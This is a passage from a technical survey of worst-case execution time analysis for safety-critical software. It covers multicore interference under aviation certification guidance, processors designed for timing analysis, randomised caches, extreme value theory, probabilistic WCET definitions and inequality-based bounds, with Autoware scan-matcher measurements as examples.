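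The worst case is even harder to measure on several cores than on one, because it also depends on how the programs overlap. Two tasks may interfere with each other for several milliseconds in one test and hardly at all in the next. Lim argues that artificial loads cannot reproduce this interference and recommends testing with realistic ones, but even a realistic load may not produce the worst overlap during a test.

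### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have published nearly identical guidance on multi-core processors. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* appeared in 2022, and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (AC 20-193) in 2024. Both cover chips with at least two active cores that run software at one of the three strictest levels, A to C. Companies may propose another way to comply with the regulations.

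The central term is "interference channel", a property of the chip or its basic software through which one program can disturb another. At levels A and B, a company has to identify these channels and verify that its countermeasures work. It must also show that the programs' combined demand for memory and other resources never exceeds what is available, and that every program has enough time when all the software is running in its final configuration.

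A company may determine each program's WCET separately if it verifies "robust time partitioning" and similar limits on memory and other resources. Robust time partitioning means that no program uses more than its share of time on its core, whether the other cores are idle or busy. The company may also determine a single program's WCET separately if it shows that interference with that program is under control. Otherwise, it must determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by a test on the real chip with all the software running. The FAA prefers such tests to simulation because the chip's internal mechanisms are proprietary and a simulation is less likely to represent them correctly.

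The guidance does not require a safe bound of the kind that aiT calculates. A test can confirm an analysis only for the overlaps that occur during the test, and the company may have missed an interference channel. Because faults may remain hidden, the guidance suggests a "safety net" outside the chip to detect and contain failures.

It assumes that each program stays on one core after the chip starts up, and it leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once. The FAA says that neither industry nor the authorities know enough about certifying multithreading of this kind.

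### Processors designed for analysis

Another approach is to design the processor so that anomalies cannot occur. Sebastian Hahn and Jan Reineke did this with SIC ("strictly in-order core"), the slightly slower pipeline that Wilhelm's group designed to suit its analysis. SIC does not predict branches, and it accesses memory in program order, so fetching an instruction from main memory has to wait until all earlier instructions have finished their memory accesses. In an ordinary in-order pipeline, a later instruction can take the bus first and delay an earlier one.

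These rules make SIC monotonic. Suppose two copies of the pipeline run the same program, and every instruction in the first copy is at least as far along as in the second. This is still true after one more clock cycle, and therefore after every later cycle, so the first copy finishes no later than the second. A hit therefore never makes the program finish later than a miss would, and the analysis can assume the miss and drop the hit.

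A ReLU network with no negative weights is similarly monotonic, so raising an input can never lower the output. Setting every input to its maximum and running the network once therefore gives the largest output over a range of inputs. But trained networks normally have negative weights too, so a lower value at one node can raise the output, and an analysis has to track both ends of each range.

Hahn and Reineke proved that SIC is monotonic, but until recently nobody had checked SIC against a formal definition of an anomaly. Rouizi and colleagues did so with a model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model. They compared pairs of runs that had the same instructions and data but differed in one cache hit or miss. A slowdown counted as an anomaly only if that difference caused it through a chain of instructions waiting for one another.

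The checker covered all branch-free programs of up to four instructions on an ordinary in-order pipeline, and up to five on SIC. The four-instruction tests took 16 hours and the five-instruction tests took eight days, for more than 21 million pairs of runs. A hit was never worse than a miss in either pipeline. Rouizi and colleagues then proved that this holds on SIC for programs of any length, provided that the two runs differ in only one hit or miss. They have no such proof for the ordinary pipeline. Earlier work had found anomalies in textbook in-order pipelines, so finding none in such short programs is weak evidence about longer ones.

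Both pipelines amplified delays. In one example on SIC, an instruction fetch took three cycles instead of one, and the program finished four cycles later. SIC's bounds remain safe because Hahn and Reineke had already proved a limit on the amplification. In this example, their limit allows for 15 extra cycles, so it is safe but far from tight.

### What industry adopted

SIC is only slightly slower than an ordinary in-order core, but many modern processors run instructions out of order and are faster than both. Other research designs make different trade-offs. PRET switches between several programs in a fixed rotation, so a program running alone cannot use the whole pipeline. It also typically uses small software-managed memories instead of caches. MINOTAuR restores branch prediction and some parallel execution to recover speed. Its designers used a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs,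 to show that it is still monotonic.

None of these designs has displaced commercial chips in aircraft, probably because a new core needs a manufacturer and few customers choose a chip because it is analysable. LRU caches, which need extra circuitry but don't reduce speed, did reach the market, including in Intel's first Pentium. Intel later switched to an approximation of LRU for the Pentium II to IV.

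Avionics companies have little choice of hardware. Ruiz writes in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* that single-core processors are becoming scarce. The easiest measures for companies to adopt are therefore settings and software for the chips on sale. They can divide the shared cache among the cores, but with four equal shares, a program whose data does not fit in a quarter of the cache has to use main memory more often. They can also switch the shared cache off, which slows down every program that needs more than its core's own small cache.

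Ruiz, who works for the software company AdaCore, describes a system that assigns every task and every hardware interrupt permanently to one core. This makes the timing easier to analyse, but an idle core cannot take over work from a busy one. If tasks on different cores have to share data, they queue for a lock and get it in order of arrival. With n cores, a task waits for at most

B = (n − 1) × C,

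where C is the longest time that any core holds the lock. For four cores and 20 microseconds, the limit is 60 microseconds. Ruiz acknowledges that many interference channels lie deep in the hardware, where software cannot directly control them. The formula covers waiting for the lock but not competition for the cache or the bus.

The simplest way to avoid interference between cores is to use only one. Green Hills Software, which sells an operating system for avionics, reports that almost all early certifications of multicore chips put every application on a single core. On a four-core chip, this leaves three-quarters of the computing power unused, and the remaining quarter is too little for demanding tasks such as combining data from many sensors. The company's early exceptions were two avionics computers from CMC Electronics, certified with software running on all four cores.

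## Randomised processors and extreme value theory

Hahn and Reineke made a processor easier to analyse by removing the features that cause anomalies. Other researchers instead added random events to the processor, hoping that a few hundred timed runs would be enough to estimate how rarely a program takes a very long time. The estimate relies on extreme value theory (EVT), which engineers also use to judge how high a river may rise in a flood.

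### The theorem on maxima

Suppose an engineer times n runs of a program and calls the longest time Mₙ. The central theorem of EVT requires the times to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that no run affects another and that all follow the same distribution. The longest of a thousand times is usually longer than the longest of ten, so the theorem first rescales Mₙ by subtracting a number bₙ and dividing by a positive number aₙ. Suppose that for some choice of these numbers the probability

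Pr[(Mₙ − bₙ) / aₙ ≤ x]

approaches a fixed distribution F(x) as n grows, and that F does not put all its weight on a single value. Then F must belong to one of three families, whatever distribution the individual times follow. The central limit theorem does something similar for averages, which approach the bell curve.

One formula covers all three families:

F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

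The location μ determines where the maxima lie, the scale σ how widely they spread, and the shape ξ how quickly very large values become rare. If ξ is negative, F is a reversed Weibull distribution, which has a highest possible value. If ξ is positive, F is a Fréchet distribution, under which very large values remain comparatively likely. At ξ = 0 the formula turns into the Gumbel distribution,

F(x) = exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)).

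This has no highest value, but far out in the tail each further σ makes an excess about 2.7 times rarer.

Suppose the longest execution time in a block of runs follows a distribution with a location of 10,000 cycles and a scale of 100 cycles. For each probability, the table gives the number of cycles that this longest time exceeds with that probability.

| Shape | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
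|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10,036 | 10,369 | 10,749 | 10,874 |
| 0 | 10,037 | 10,460 | 11,382 | 12,072 |
| 0.1 | 10,037 | 10,584 | 12,981 | 16,943 |

For the Gumbel distribution, the last figure is 10,000 + 100 × ln(10⁹). For a shape of 0.1, it is 10,000 + (100/0.1) × [(10⁹)^0.1 − 1]. The three curves differ by only a cycle at the median, where most of the data lie, but by thousands of cycles at one in a billion. A small sample is therefore a poor guide to the shape, although the one-in-a-billion figure depends heavily on it. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean mention a Gumbel and a Fréchet curve that both fitted the same timer measurements but gave 7.7 and 5,900 milliseconds, respectively, at one in a billion.

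The theorem also describes a limit as blocks grow, and real blocks are finite. A running time is a whole number of cycles, and a program that always stops has only finitely many possible times. If the blocks were enormous, nearly every one would contain the longest possible time, so nearly all the maxima would be equal, a case the theorem excludes. A smooth curve can therefore only approximate the maxima of moderately sized blocks.

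### Fitting the curve

In the block maxima method, an engineer divides the runs into blocks, for example 1,000 runs into 20 blocks of 50, and keeps only the longest time from each. Larger blocks bring the distribution of the maxima closer to the theorem's limit but leave fewer maxima to fit a distribution to.

If the engineer assumes a Gumbel distribution, only the location and the scale remain to be found. A fraction q of the maxima should fall below

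μ + σ × [−ln(−ln q)].

The engineer sorts the maxima and plots them against the term in square brackets. If the assumption is right, the points lie close to a straight line with slope σ and intercept μ. In the example, half of the maxima fall below 10,037 cycles and nine-tenths below 10,225. The bracketed term is 0.367 at one-half and 2.250 at nine-tenths, so the slope is (10,225 − 10,037)/(2.250 − 0.367), or about 100.

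The probabilities on this curve are per block. A block of 50 independent runs is about 50 times as likely as a single run to include a very long execution time, so a probability of one in a billion per block is about one in 50 billion per run.

Setting the shape to zero, which gives a Gumbel distribution, makes the estimates steadier. Silva and colleagues tested this in 2017 on a processor with a randomised cache and bus, and Davis and Cucu-Grosjean summarise the results. When they let the data determine the shape, the estimates varied a lot from sample to sample and were unreliable. The Gumbel estimates were only a few per cent above the longest time in 100 million runs. But on artificial data with a positive shape, the Gumbel estimates were too low.

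### Ten dice and one bad combination

Davis and Cucu-Grosjean use two imaginary programs to show when extrapolation works. The first has ten instructions, each of which randomly takes one to six cycles, so its running time is like the sum of ten dice rolls. The worst case is ten sixes, which happens about once in 60 million runs. A thousand runs will almost certainly miss it, but they show how much the running time varies, and EVT can estimate the tail from that.

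The second program has ten inputs, each a number from one to six, and usually takes between 10 and 60 cycles. One combination of inputs causes a hardware conflict, and the program then takes 600 cycles. If a tester draws the inputs at random, this combination is as rare as ten sixes. But the ordinary runs give no evidence of it, so EVT will probably give an estimate far below 600.

The running times of the second program are i.i.d. too, as long as the tester draws the inputs at random, so meeting the theorem's condition is not enough. Also, nobody draws the inputs at random in real use, and the bad combination might come up every day. With language models, repeated replies to one fixed prompt are i.i.d., but users' prompts need not be.

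Ordinary caches can behave like the second program. Most caches are divided into sets that each hold a few blocks, and a block's address determines its set. *Using Randomized Caches in Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Quiñones, Berger and colleagues, 2009) simulated a loop that calls five small functions in turn. The code took up 132 bytes, and the cache held 256. The simulation covered every possible arrangement of the functions in memory. With LRU replacement, 94% of accesses were hits in about nine arrangements out of ten. In roughly one arrangement in 10,000, the functions competed for the same sets and each pushed out the next one. The hit rate then fell to 41%, which means about ten times as many misses. Any small change to a program can move its functions, so an engineer could end up with such an arrangement without noticing.

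The researchers then had the cache remove a random block from the set instead of the least recently used one. In a million runs of the worst arrangement, the hit rate never fell below 64%. A long series of misses now required many separate unlucky draws, as with the dice.

### Forcing the slowest case or randomising

Cazorla, Vardanega and colleagues (2013) explain in *Upper-bounding Program Execution Time with Extreme Value Theory* why they distrust EVT on ordinary processors. Engineers cannot use the theory to check whether their test runs represent runs in actual use. To ensure this, they would have to control everything that affects the running time, including the program path, data, starting state and memory layout. With 128 cache sets and ten pieces of code and data, there are 128⁹ (more than nine billion billion) layouts that can affect the cache differently.

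They recommend changing the processor so that the engineer has less to control. Some operations can be made to always take their longest time. For example, a multiplier might need one cycle if one of the numbers is zero and four cycles otherwise. If it always takes four cycles during the tests, the choice of numbers no longer affects its timing. Treating every cache access as a miss would also be safe, but much too slow, so they make the cache random instead. The frequencies in the tests then approach real probabilities, because the same random process operates in the tests and in use.

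Cucu-Grosjean, Santinelli and colleagues had already turned this idea into a procedure in 2012, in *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis for Multi-path Programs*. They wrote that their approach was "to bring the behaviour closer to the model", and that the method does not work on a standard processor without randomised timing. Randomised smoothing, a technique for neural networks, similarly adds random noise to a system so that statistics can apply to it.

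The simulated processor has caches that remove a random block after each miss. A hit takes one cycle and a miss takes 100. The method requires a test mode in which operations such as division always take their longest time. Memory accesses whose address depends on the input must bypass the cache, and the hardware must return to the same starting state before every run. Then only the cache's random choices can change the running time on any one path through the program.

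An engineer begins with about 100 runs and fits a Gumbel curve to the block maxima. After every further 50 runs or so, the engineer refits the curve and adds up the squared differences between the old curve and the new one. Once this sum has stayed below 0.1 for five rounds in a row, the engineer stops measuring and extends the curve to the required probability. The eight test programs, from a standard collection for embedded systems, needed between 300 and 650 runs each.

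Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues also tested whether the running times were i.i.d. To check that the distribution stayed the same, they compared two random samples from one pool of 10,000 runs. Such samples look alike even if the times drifted during the measurements, so the test could hardly detect drift. A second test checked whether times above and below the average followed each other as they would by chance. All the programs passed, but passing does not prove independence. The better argument for independence is that the hardware starts every run from the same state and makes new random draws.

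This argument depends on the random number generator. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean report that one program failed the i.i.d. tests on a LEON3, a processor used in spacecraft, when the cache used its standard "random" setting. The program passed after researchers installed a better generator. Random hardware also cannot make every program's times independent. A program that cycles through five modes, each slower than the last, produces a regular pattern of times on any processor.

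### How good the estimates were

For a task that runs 100 times a second, aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per run, the same figure as for Butler and Finelli's flight computer. Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues miscalculated this as about 10⁻¹³, but they extended their curves to 10⁻¹⁶, which is low enough to cover the correct figure.

Nobody can observe such rare times directly, so they compared their estimates with a static probabilistic analysis, which assigns probabilities to the possible times of each instruction and combines them. Suppose an instruction takes 1 cycle with probability 0.9 and 100 cycles with probability 0.1. If two such instructions are independent, together they take 2 cycles with probability 0.81, 101 cycles with probability 0.18, and 200 cycles with probability 0.01. Repeating this for every instruction gives a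 distribution for the whole program.

The simulated processor in this comparison had only an instruction cache. The EVT estimates were 2 to 9% above the static results at 10⁻¹³ and 3 to 15% above at 10⁻¹⁶. Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues took the static results to be exact, but later work showed that the static method usually gave figures well above the true ones. Liliana Cucu-Grosjean, who led the 2012 work, and Davis therefore conclude that the comparison reveals little about absolute accuracy. The EVT estimates were on the safe side in these tests, but they may have been much more than 15% too high.

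The result is a probabilistic WCET (pWCET), a curve meant to bound the probability that a run exceeds any given time. It applies only to the paths the engineer has tested. Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial program whose longest path they knew. The estimate did not cover that path when none of the 10,000 runs took it, but as long as some runs did, their share of the total made little difference to the estimate. Testing every path is rarely possible in a complex program, and the number of runs needed grows with the number of paths.

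A later technique pads the program so that the running time of every path is at least as bad as that of any path in the original. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean report that this made the code 20 to 100% larger and raised the timing estimates by up to 50%.

### Reineke's objections

Reineke (2014) argued in *Randomized Caches Considered Harmful in Hard Real-Time Systems* that a conventional LRU cache is better for both static analysis and measurement.

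The first argument concerns a cache that replaces blocks at random. The cache has room for two blocks and starts empty, and a program accesses the blocks a, b, c, a, b, c. The first three accesses are misses. A published formula gives each of the last three at least a (1 − ½)² = 1/4 chance of being a hit, because each block has to survive up to two random removals. This is correct for each access on its own, but an analysis that treats the three accesses as independent finds a (1/4)³ = 1/64 chance that all of them are hits. All three cannot be hits, because c has to replace either a or b when it first arrives, so at least one of the next two accesses is a miss. The program therefore always has at least four misses, but the analysis gives this a probability of only 63/64.

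The error is small here, but it makes the program look faster than it is, so the result is not a safe bound. A corrected formula avoids the error by giving some accesses no chance of a hit. With that formula, random replacement never does better than LRU given the same information. For example, if a program returns to a block after three other accesses and the cache holds eight blocks, LRU guarantees a hit, while the formula for random replacement guarantees only a 67% chance of one.

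Reineke also pointed out that the conditions of the 2012 method make random replacement unnecessary. If the cache starts empty and the input cannot affect which cached blocks a path uses, an LRU cache behaves identically on every run of that path. One measurement is then enough to find the path's worst case, whereas a random cache needs hundreds of measurements.

The last objection concerns random placement, in which the processor assigns each block to a random set at the start of a run. Designers wanted random placement because a cache where any block can go anywhere, like the one in the 2012 simulations, is slow and uses a lot of energy. In a cache with small sets, random placement adds randomness that random replacement alone cannot provide.

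Reineke considered a loop that accesses a, b, a, b in a cache with a million sets that hold one block each. In nearly every run the two blocks go to different sets, and the program has only two misses. In one run in a million they share a set and push each other out, so every access is a miss. A test of 10,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of including such a case. The other runs look the same as those of a program that accesses a once and then only b, which can never have more than two misses. The data given to EVT are then the same for both programs, so it cannot give a safe estimate for the first and a tight one for the second.

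A million sets is unrealistic, as Reineke admitted, but a similar problem arises with 100 sets that hold three blocks each and a loop over four blocks. The probability that all four land in the same set is (1/100)³, again one in a million. This is the bad combination from the second imaginary program, but here the randomisation has introduced it.

### The reply

In 2015 several of the method's developers, including Mezzetti and Ziccardi, replied in *Randomized Caches Can Be Pretty Useful to Hard Real-Time Systems*. They accepted that Reineke's conclusion about static analysis had been tenable when he wrote it, but argued that newer analyses had overtaken it. In their example, a program goes through five blocks twice, using a cache that holds four. LRU always removes the block that the program needs next, so all ten accesses miss. With random replacement, a newer analysis could safely give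 four of the last five accesses a hit probability of (3/4)⁴, or about 32%.

This disproves the claim that LRU is always better. It does not show that random replacement is better overall, and Mezzetti and colleagues did not say that it was. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean conclude that LRU does better if the blocks in a loop fit in the cache, and random replacement does better if they do not.

Mezzetti and colleagues also objected that a measurement of an LRU cache is valid only for one arrangement of the program in memory, which can change when software is added or relinked. This is true of the set-based caches in most processors. But a finished program on an aircraft normally has a fixed arrangement, which engineers can measure, so the objection matters most while the software is still changing.

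They also argued that a conventional analysis has to include any disastrous arrangement it cannot rule out, however unlikely, whereas with random placement such an arrangement counts only in proportion to its probability. This helps if the authorities accept a probability in place of an absolute bound and the engineers know that probability.

Mezzetti and colleagues conceded that the objection about rare placements was valid for the original method. They pointed to a newer technique, Heart of Gold, which calculates the probability p of a bad placement and then requires enough runs to observe one. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, keeping the chance of missing it below one in a billion takes about 20.7/p runs. If p is one in a million, that is about 21 million runs instead of a few hundred. Engineers can also test with a smaller cache, in which blocks share a set more often.

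### Rare placements after 2015

The calculation was difficult. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean explain that the first version worked only for programs that use all their blocks equally often, for example in one big loop without branches. On a set of benchmark programs, the early formulas always gave too few runs. A later method simulated the possible conflicts one by one. Even with only the 15 most used addresses, this took 27 hours per program on a cluster running 100 jobs at once. A faster version used a rule of thumb to choose which conflicts to simulate, with no proof that it would find the worst ones. In their survey of research up to August 2018, Davis and Cucu-Grosjean found no practical solution that gives trustworthy results for realistic programs.

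So Reineke was right about random placement, and the problem affected more than the original method. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean list a dozen papers whose results they consider questionable because the researchers apparently had not checked for rare bad placements. Two of these are avionics case studies by Wartel and colleagues. In the first, from 2013, they ran flight software on a simulated version of the A380's processor with randomised caches. Their estimates were only 0.1 to 3.8% above the longest times observed with conventional caches. One would expect such close agreement if the method worked well, but also if the test runs had missed the slow placements.

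Some researchers tried to do without special hardware by building many versions of the program, each arranged differently in memory. They timed each version once, fitted a curve to the results, and proposed to install a single version in the product. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean reject this because the curve describes a random choice among all the versions, while the product runs the same one every time. Suppose one version in 1,000 is slow. Before the manufacturer picks a version, the risk of a slow run is one in 1,000, but if it picks the slow one, every run is slow.

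Rearranging the program before every run would avoid this error, but the product would then run untested arrangements, which many industries do not accept. Random caches require custom chips, which face the same obstacles as SIC. Researchers have therefore also applied EVT to processors already on the market.

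## Extrapolating running times measured on ordinary processors

Running times also vary on processors without randomised caches, depending on the inputs, the state of the hardware and the activity of other programs. Engineers can fit a curve to the longest of these times too, but nothing in the hardware makes the tests resemble real use.

### Whether the tests represent real use

*Open Challenges for Probabilistic Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time* (Jiménez Gil, Bate and colleagues, 2017) calls a sample of running times representative if it contains cases similar to the extreme ones in actual use, distributed so that EVT gives an acceptably safe estimate. Such a sample is hard to collect because the longest paths through a program often handle emergencies, which are dangerous to reproduce on a real system. The paper's example is a car's steering software during a tyre blowout. Engineers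 can connect the computer to a simulated car instead, but the simulation is never entirely realistic.

A goodness-of-fit test does not help, because it only compares the curve with the measurements. If no test run includes a blowout, the curve can fit perfectly and still give an estimate that is far too low. Milutinovic, Mezzetti and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop the randomised method, blame much of the distrust of EVT on people who checked only whether the times were i.i.d. (*On uses of Extreme Value Theory fit for industrial-quality WCET analysis*, 2017).

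Tests that cover every path cannot show how often each path will occur in use. Milutinovic and colleagues timed ten paths through the software of a train-protection system, on a processor with randomised caches. When they pooled the times for one pair of paths and fitted a single curve, it fell below the separate curves for both paths. For another pair, the pooled curve was far above both. They recommend fitting a curve to each path and taking the highest one at each probability. This method does not require knowing how often each path occurs, but it still does not account for paths that nobody tested.

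### Results on unmodified hardware

Most published estimates come from simulators or controlled environments. In *On vulnerabilities in EVT-based timing analysis* (2023), Vasconcelos, Lima and colleagues applied extreme value theory (EVT) to running times from a multicore processor and used statistical tools to check each of the method's requirements. Toba, Yano and Azumi, summarizing that study in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025), report that the requirements often did not hold.

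An example is the scan matcher in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, which locates the car by aligning each laser scan with a map. In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, Takano (2026) timed the matcher on an AMD processor under Linux, with one core reserved for the test and a fixed clock speed. Each series had 1,000 runs on the same input, and Takano fitted a curve to the longest 5% of the times.

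The correlation between a running time and those shortly before it reached 0.74, although neither the input nor the program had changed. In independent data it would be about 0.03. One of the 18 fitted curves also failed to match the data it came from. Takano had decided in advance to extrapolate only if the data passed both checks, and therefore gave no probabilities for longer times. One of the rejected estimates was only 6.5% above the longest observed time, so it would have looked reasonable.

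Engineers can work around dependence between running times by sampling the measurements at random. Jiménez Gil and colleagues report that this produced i.i.d. samples more effectively than randomised hardware did. But it changes only the sample, so any slow runs that follow each other in the car will still do so.

### Is an exponential tail safe?

Instead of dividing the runs into blocks, engineers often keep every time above a threshold and fit a curve to the excesses, as Takano did. For a high threshold, EVT gives

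Pr[excess > x] = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where ξ is the same shape as before and σ is again a scale. If ξ is negative, no excess can be greater than −σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail, which corresponds to the Gumbel distribution for block maxima.

In *The Misconception of Exponential Tail Upper-Bounding in Probabilistic Real-Time*, Reghenzani, Massari and Fornaciari (2018) dispute the claim by several researchers that an exponential tail is always a safe choice for a program with a negative shape. They point out that the exponential curve lies above every curve with a negative ξ when σ is the same, but that assuming an exponential tail changes the fitted σ. The fitted σ then matches the average excess in the data, and the average of the true distribution is σ/(1 − ξ). If the true shape is −0.4 and the true scale is 140, the average is 100, so the exponential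 fit has a scale of 100.

| Excess over the threshold | True probability of a larger one | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 61% |
| 100 | 43% | 37% |
| 179 | 17% | 17% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 350 | 0 | 3% |

For excesses below 179, the exponential fit underestimates the risk. Reghenzani and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on an exponential tail without knowing ξ, because the crossing point depends on ξ and has no upper limit. It does depend on ξ, but it is always below twice the average excess. At twice the average, the exponential fit gives a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, and the true probability is [(1 + ξ)/(1 − ξ)]^(−1/ξ), which is lower for every ξ between −1 and 0. For an even lower ξ, no excess can be more than twice the average. Engineers care about much smaller probabilities, of one in a million or less. In the example, the exponential fit puts the one-in-a-million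 excess at 1,382, although no excess can be greater than 350.

So Milutinovic and colleagues are right that, for a tail with a negative shape, the exponential curve is safe at low probabilities. They go further and recommend it for every real-time program, because every such program has a longest possible running time. They ran a signal-processing program 1,000 times on a randomised processor. An exponential fit to the 40 longest times put the one-in-10¹⁵ running time at about 5.56 million cycles. Fitting the 95 longest times with the shape left free gave more than 23 million. Five million further runs agreed with the exponential curve, but they provide little evidence about a probability of one in 10¹⁵.

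An exponential curve can be unsafe even when a program has a longest possible running time. The program whose one bad combination of inputs takes 600 cycles has such a limit, but an exponential fit to its ordinary runs would fall far short of that limit. Milutinovic and colleagues would call this sample of ordinary runs unrepresentative.

### Program B

Even a correct curve for a single run can lead to wrong conclusions about several runs together. Whether a task meets its deadline usually depends on many runs of several programs, and the calculation is much easier if engineers can treat these runs as independent. In 2019, Davis and Cucu-Grosjean defined the pWCET as the lowest curve that bounds the distribution of a program's running time in every valid scenario of operation. Bozhko, Marković and colleagues show in *What Really is pWCET?* (2023) that this definition alone does not justify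 treating runs as independent.

They use an example from Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, who had also warned of the problem. Program B has four paths, which take 10, 20, 30 and 40 time units, each plus or minus 2. Successive runs always take these paths in turn, but nobody knows which path comes first. Any given run is therefore equally likely to take any of the four, and its pWCET is 12, 22, 32 or 42 units with a probability of one quarter each.

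Program B starts every 50 units and has priority over a second task, which needs 110 units of processor time within the first 200. Program B runs four times in that period and takes each path once. These runs use at least 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 − 8 = 92 units, which leaves at most 108, so the second task always misses its deadline.

If we treat the four runs as independent, there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely combinations of paths. The second task meets its deadline if the four times add up to no more than 90, as four runs of 12 units do. That happens in 66 combinations, which gives the task a 26% chance of meeting its deadline. This result is far too optimistic, even though every individual time is pessimistic, because the calculation includes series of short runs that can never happen. Multiplying the failure rates of an AI agent's successive steps can go wrong in the same way if a failure at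 one step makes another more likely.

### A definition that allows independence

Bozhko and colleagues propose a stricter definition. It starts from the set of all possible histories of the system, including its inputs and hardware faults. Each history has a probability, which nobody needs to know. For each run of a program, it must be possible to divide the histories into groups so that, within any one group, the running time of that run is independent of the times of all other runs. A curve F, which gives the probability of a time of at most x, is a pWCET if

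Pr[time > x, given the group] ≤ 1 − F(x)

for every x, every group and every run of the program. The condition must also hold separately for each possible pattern of arrival times.

For Program B, we can group the histories by the first path. Within a group, the path of every later run is fixed, and only the variation of 2 units remains, which Bozhko and colleagues assume to be independent. Every run takes the longest path in one of the four groups, and the pWCET must cover that group too, so the tightest pWCET is 40 plus or minus 2. With this pWCET, four runs take at least 152 units, and the calculation now correctly shows that the second task fails. However, it gives a total of about 160 units instead of the true 100. Bozhko and colleagues note that a pWCET may offer little benefit for programs that behave almost deterministically.

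They then prove that engineers can replace each actual running time with an independent draw from such a curve without underestimating the probability of a late finish. They checked the proof with Coq, a proof assistant. The theorem assumes that a longer run never makes any task finish earlier, and some schedulers violate this. In one of their examples, a job takes 3 or 4 units with equal probability, and an urgent job arrives 4 units after the first one starts. If the first job takes 4 units, the urgent job runs next. If it takes 3, the processor has already started a less urgent job, which it cannot interrupt, and the urgent job is late. The true probability of lateness is one half, but a "pessimistic" curve in which the first job takes 4 or 5 units gives a probability of zero.

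The practical difficulty is finding suitable groups. Bozhko and colleagues point to a robotics study in which running times depended on a hidden state of the program and were independent once the state was known. Each state then forms a group, and for each running time the pWCET uses the state most likely to exceed it. It is still not known which existing estimation methods satisfy the new definition.

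### Inequalities in place of a fitted tail

Some researchers avoid the choice of a tail altogether. Markov's inequality says that a quantity X that is never negative satisfies

Pr[X ≥ b] ≤ E(X)/b,

where E(X) is its average. If a program takes 10 milliseconds on average, at most a tenth of its runs can take 100 milliseconds or more, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average above 10. This holds for every distribution, but it is very loose.

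In 2022, Vilardell and colleagues made it tighter by raising the times to a power k, which gives

Pr[X ≥ b] ≤ E(Xᵏ)/bᵏ.

Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds in nine runs out of ten and 20 milliseconds in the tenth. The inequality limits the probability of 40 milliseconds or more to 27.5% for k = 1, to 8.1% for k = 2 and to about 0.01% for k = 10. The MEMIK method tries many powers k and uses the lowest bound.

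High powers work badly if a few runs are very long, because those runs then dominate the average. For one part of Autoware, which estimates the car's acceleration, MEMIK's one-in-a-thousand time was about twice the longest time ever observed. Toba and colleagues therefore replaced the power with functions that flatten out for large values, based on the arctangent or the hyperbolic tangent. The inequality remains true for any function f that is never negative and never decreases:

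Pr[X ≥ b] ≤ E(f(X))/f(b).

They tested the methods on a million samples from each of 12 artificial distributions, and estimated times at probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁵. No estimate was too low. The arctangent was the most consistent of the three methods. For one distribution, MEMIK's estimate at 10⁻¹⁵ was very close to the true value, and its estimates at lower probabilities might have been too low.

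For a test on real software, they ran Autoware with a simulated car and recorded a million running times for each of five routines. They made estimates from 10,000 of these and used the full million to find the time that a run exceeds with probability one in 100,000. The table gives each estimate divided by that time.

| Routine | Powers (MEMIK) | Arctangent | Hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
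| A | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| B | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| C | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| D | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| E | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

All the estimates were safe and 9 to 43% too high, which is similar to aiT's results for Airbus. But aiT's bounds cover every run, while these estimates reach only one power of ten beyond the data. Toba and colleagues did not test EVT themselves but refer to the 2022 paper, in which MEMIK did better than EVT-based methods.

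The inequalities hold for the true average, but engineers have only a sample average. The difference matters most when k is large. In the program with one bad combination, that combination occurs once in about 60 million runs, yet with k = 10 it accounts for more than 99% of the true average of Xᵏ, because 600¹⁰ is so large. A sample of a million runs will almost certainly miss it. As k grows, a bound calculated from a sample also falls towards zero for every time longer than the longest one observed. All three methods therefore need an extra rule that limits k, which makes some of their estimates looser.

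The artificial distributions did not test this weakness, because their rarest component made up 1% of the runs, so a million samples contained about 10,000 examples of it. Toba and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs representative measurements and leave how to get them to future work. Unlike EVT, the inequalities don't require a guess about the shape of the tail, but missing events and dependence between runs remain problems.

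### Counting the work and measuring the time

Recording the million running times took Toba and colleagues about two weeks, even in simulation, so they did not try to check rarer times. At that rate, recording a billion would take 38 years.

Takano looked for the slow cases directly. The scan matcher compares the points of a laser scan with nearby parts of the map, adjusts its estimate of the car's position and repeats. In a version written in the programming language Rust, Takano limited it to 31 passes, 2,000 points and 64 nearby map elements per point. It can therefore never make more than

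31 × 2,000 × 64 = 3,968,000

comparisons. The program itself enforces these limits. It rejects a scan with too many points, and if it finds a 65th map element, it keeps the first 64 and marks the result as unreliable. Takano checked the counts with randomised tests but did not prove the limit formally.

A program makes the same number of comparisons every time it runs on the same input, whereas its running time varies, so counting comparisons keeps noise from misleading a search for bad inputs. Takano constructed an input that reaches the limit exactly, then timed it and nine others 3,000 times each. The longest run took 610.5 milliseconds in the Rust version and 988.2 in Autoware's C++ version, while a new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds. When Takano replayed scans from a real drive through Istanbul, the longest times were only 57.2 and 133.3 milliseconds.

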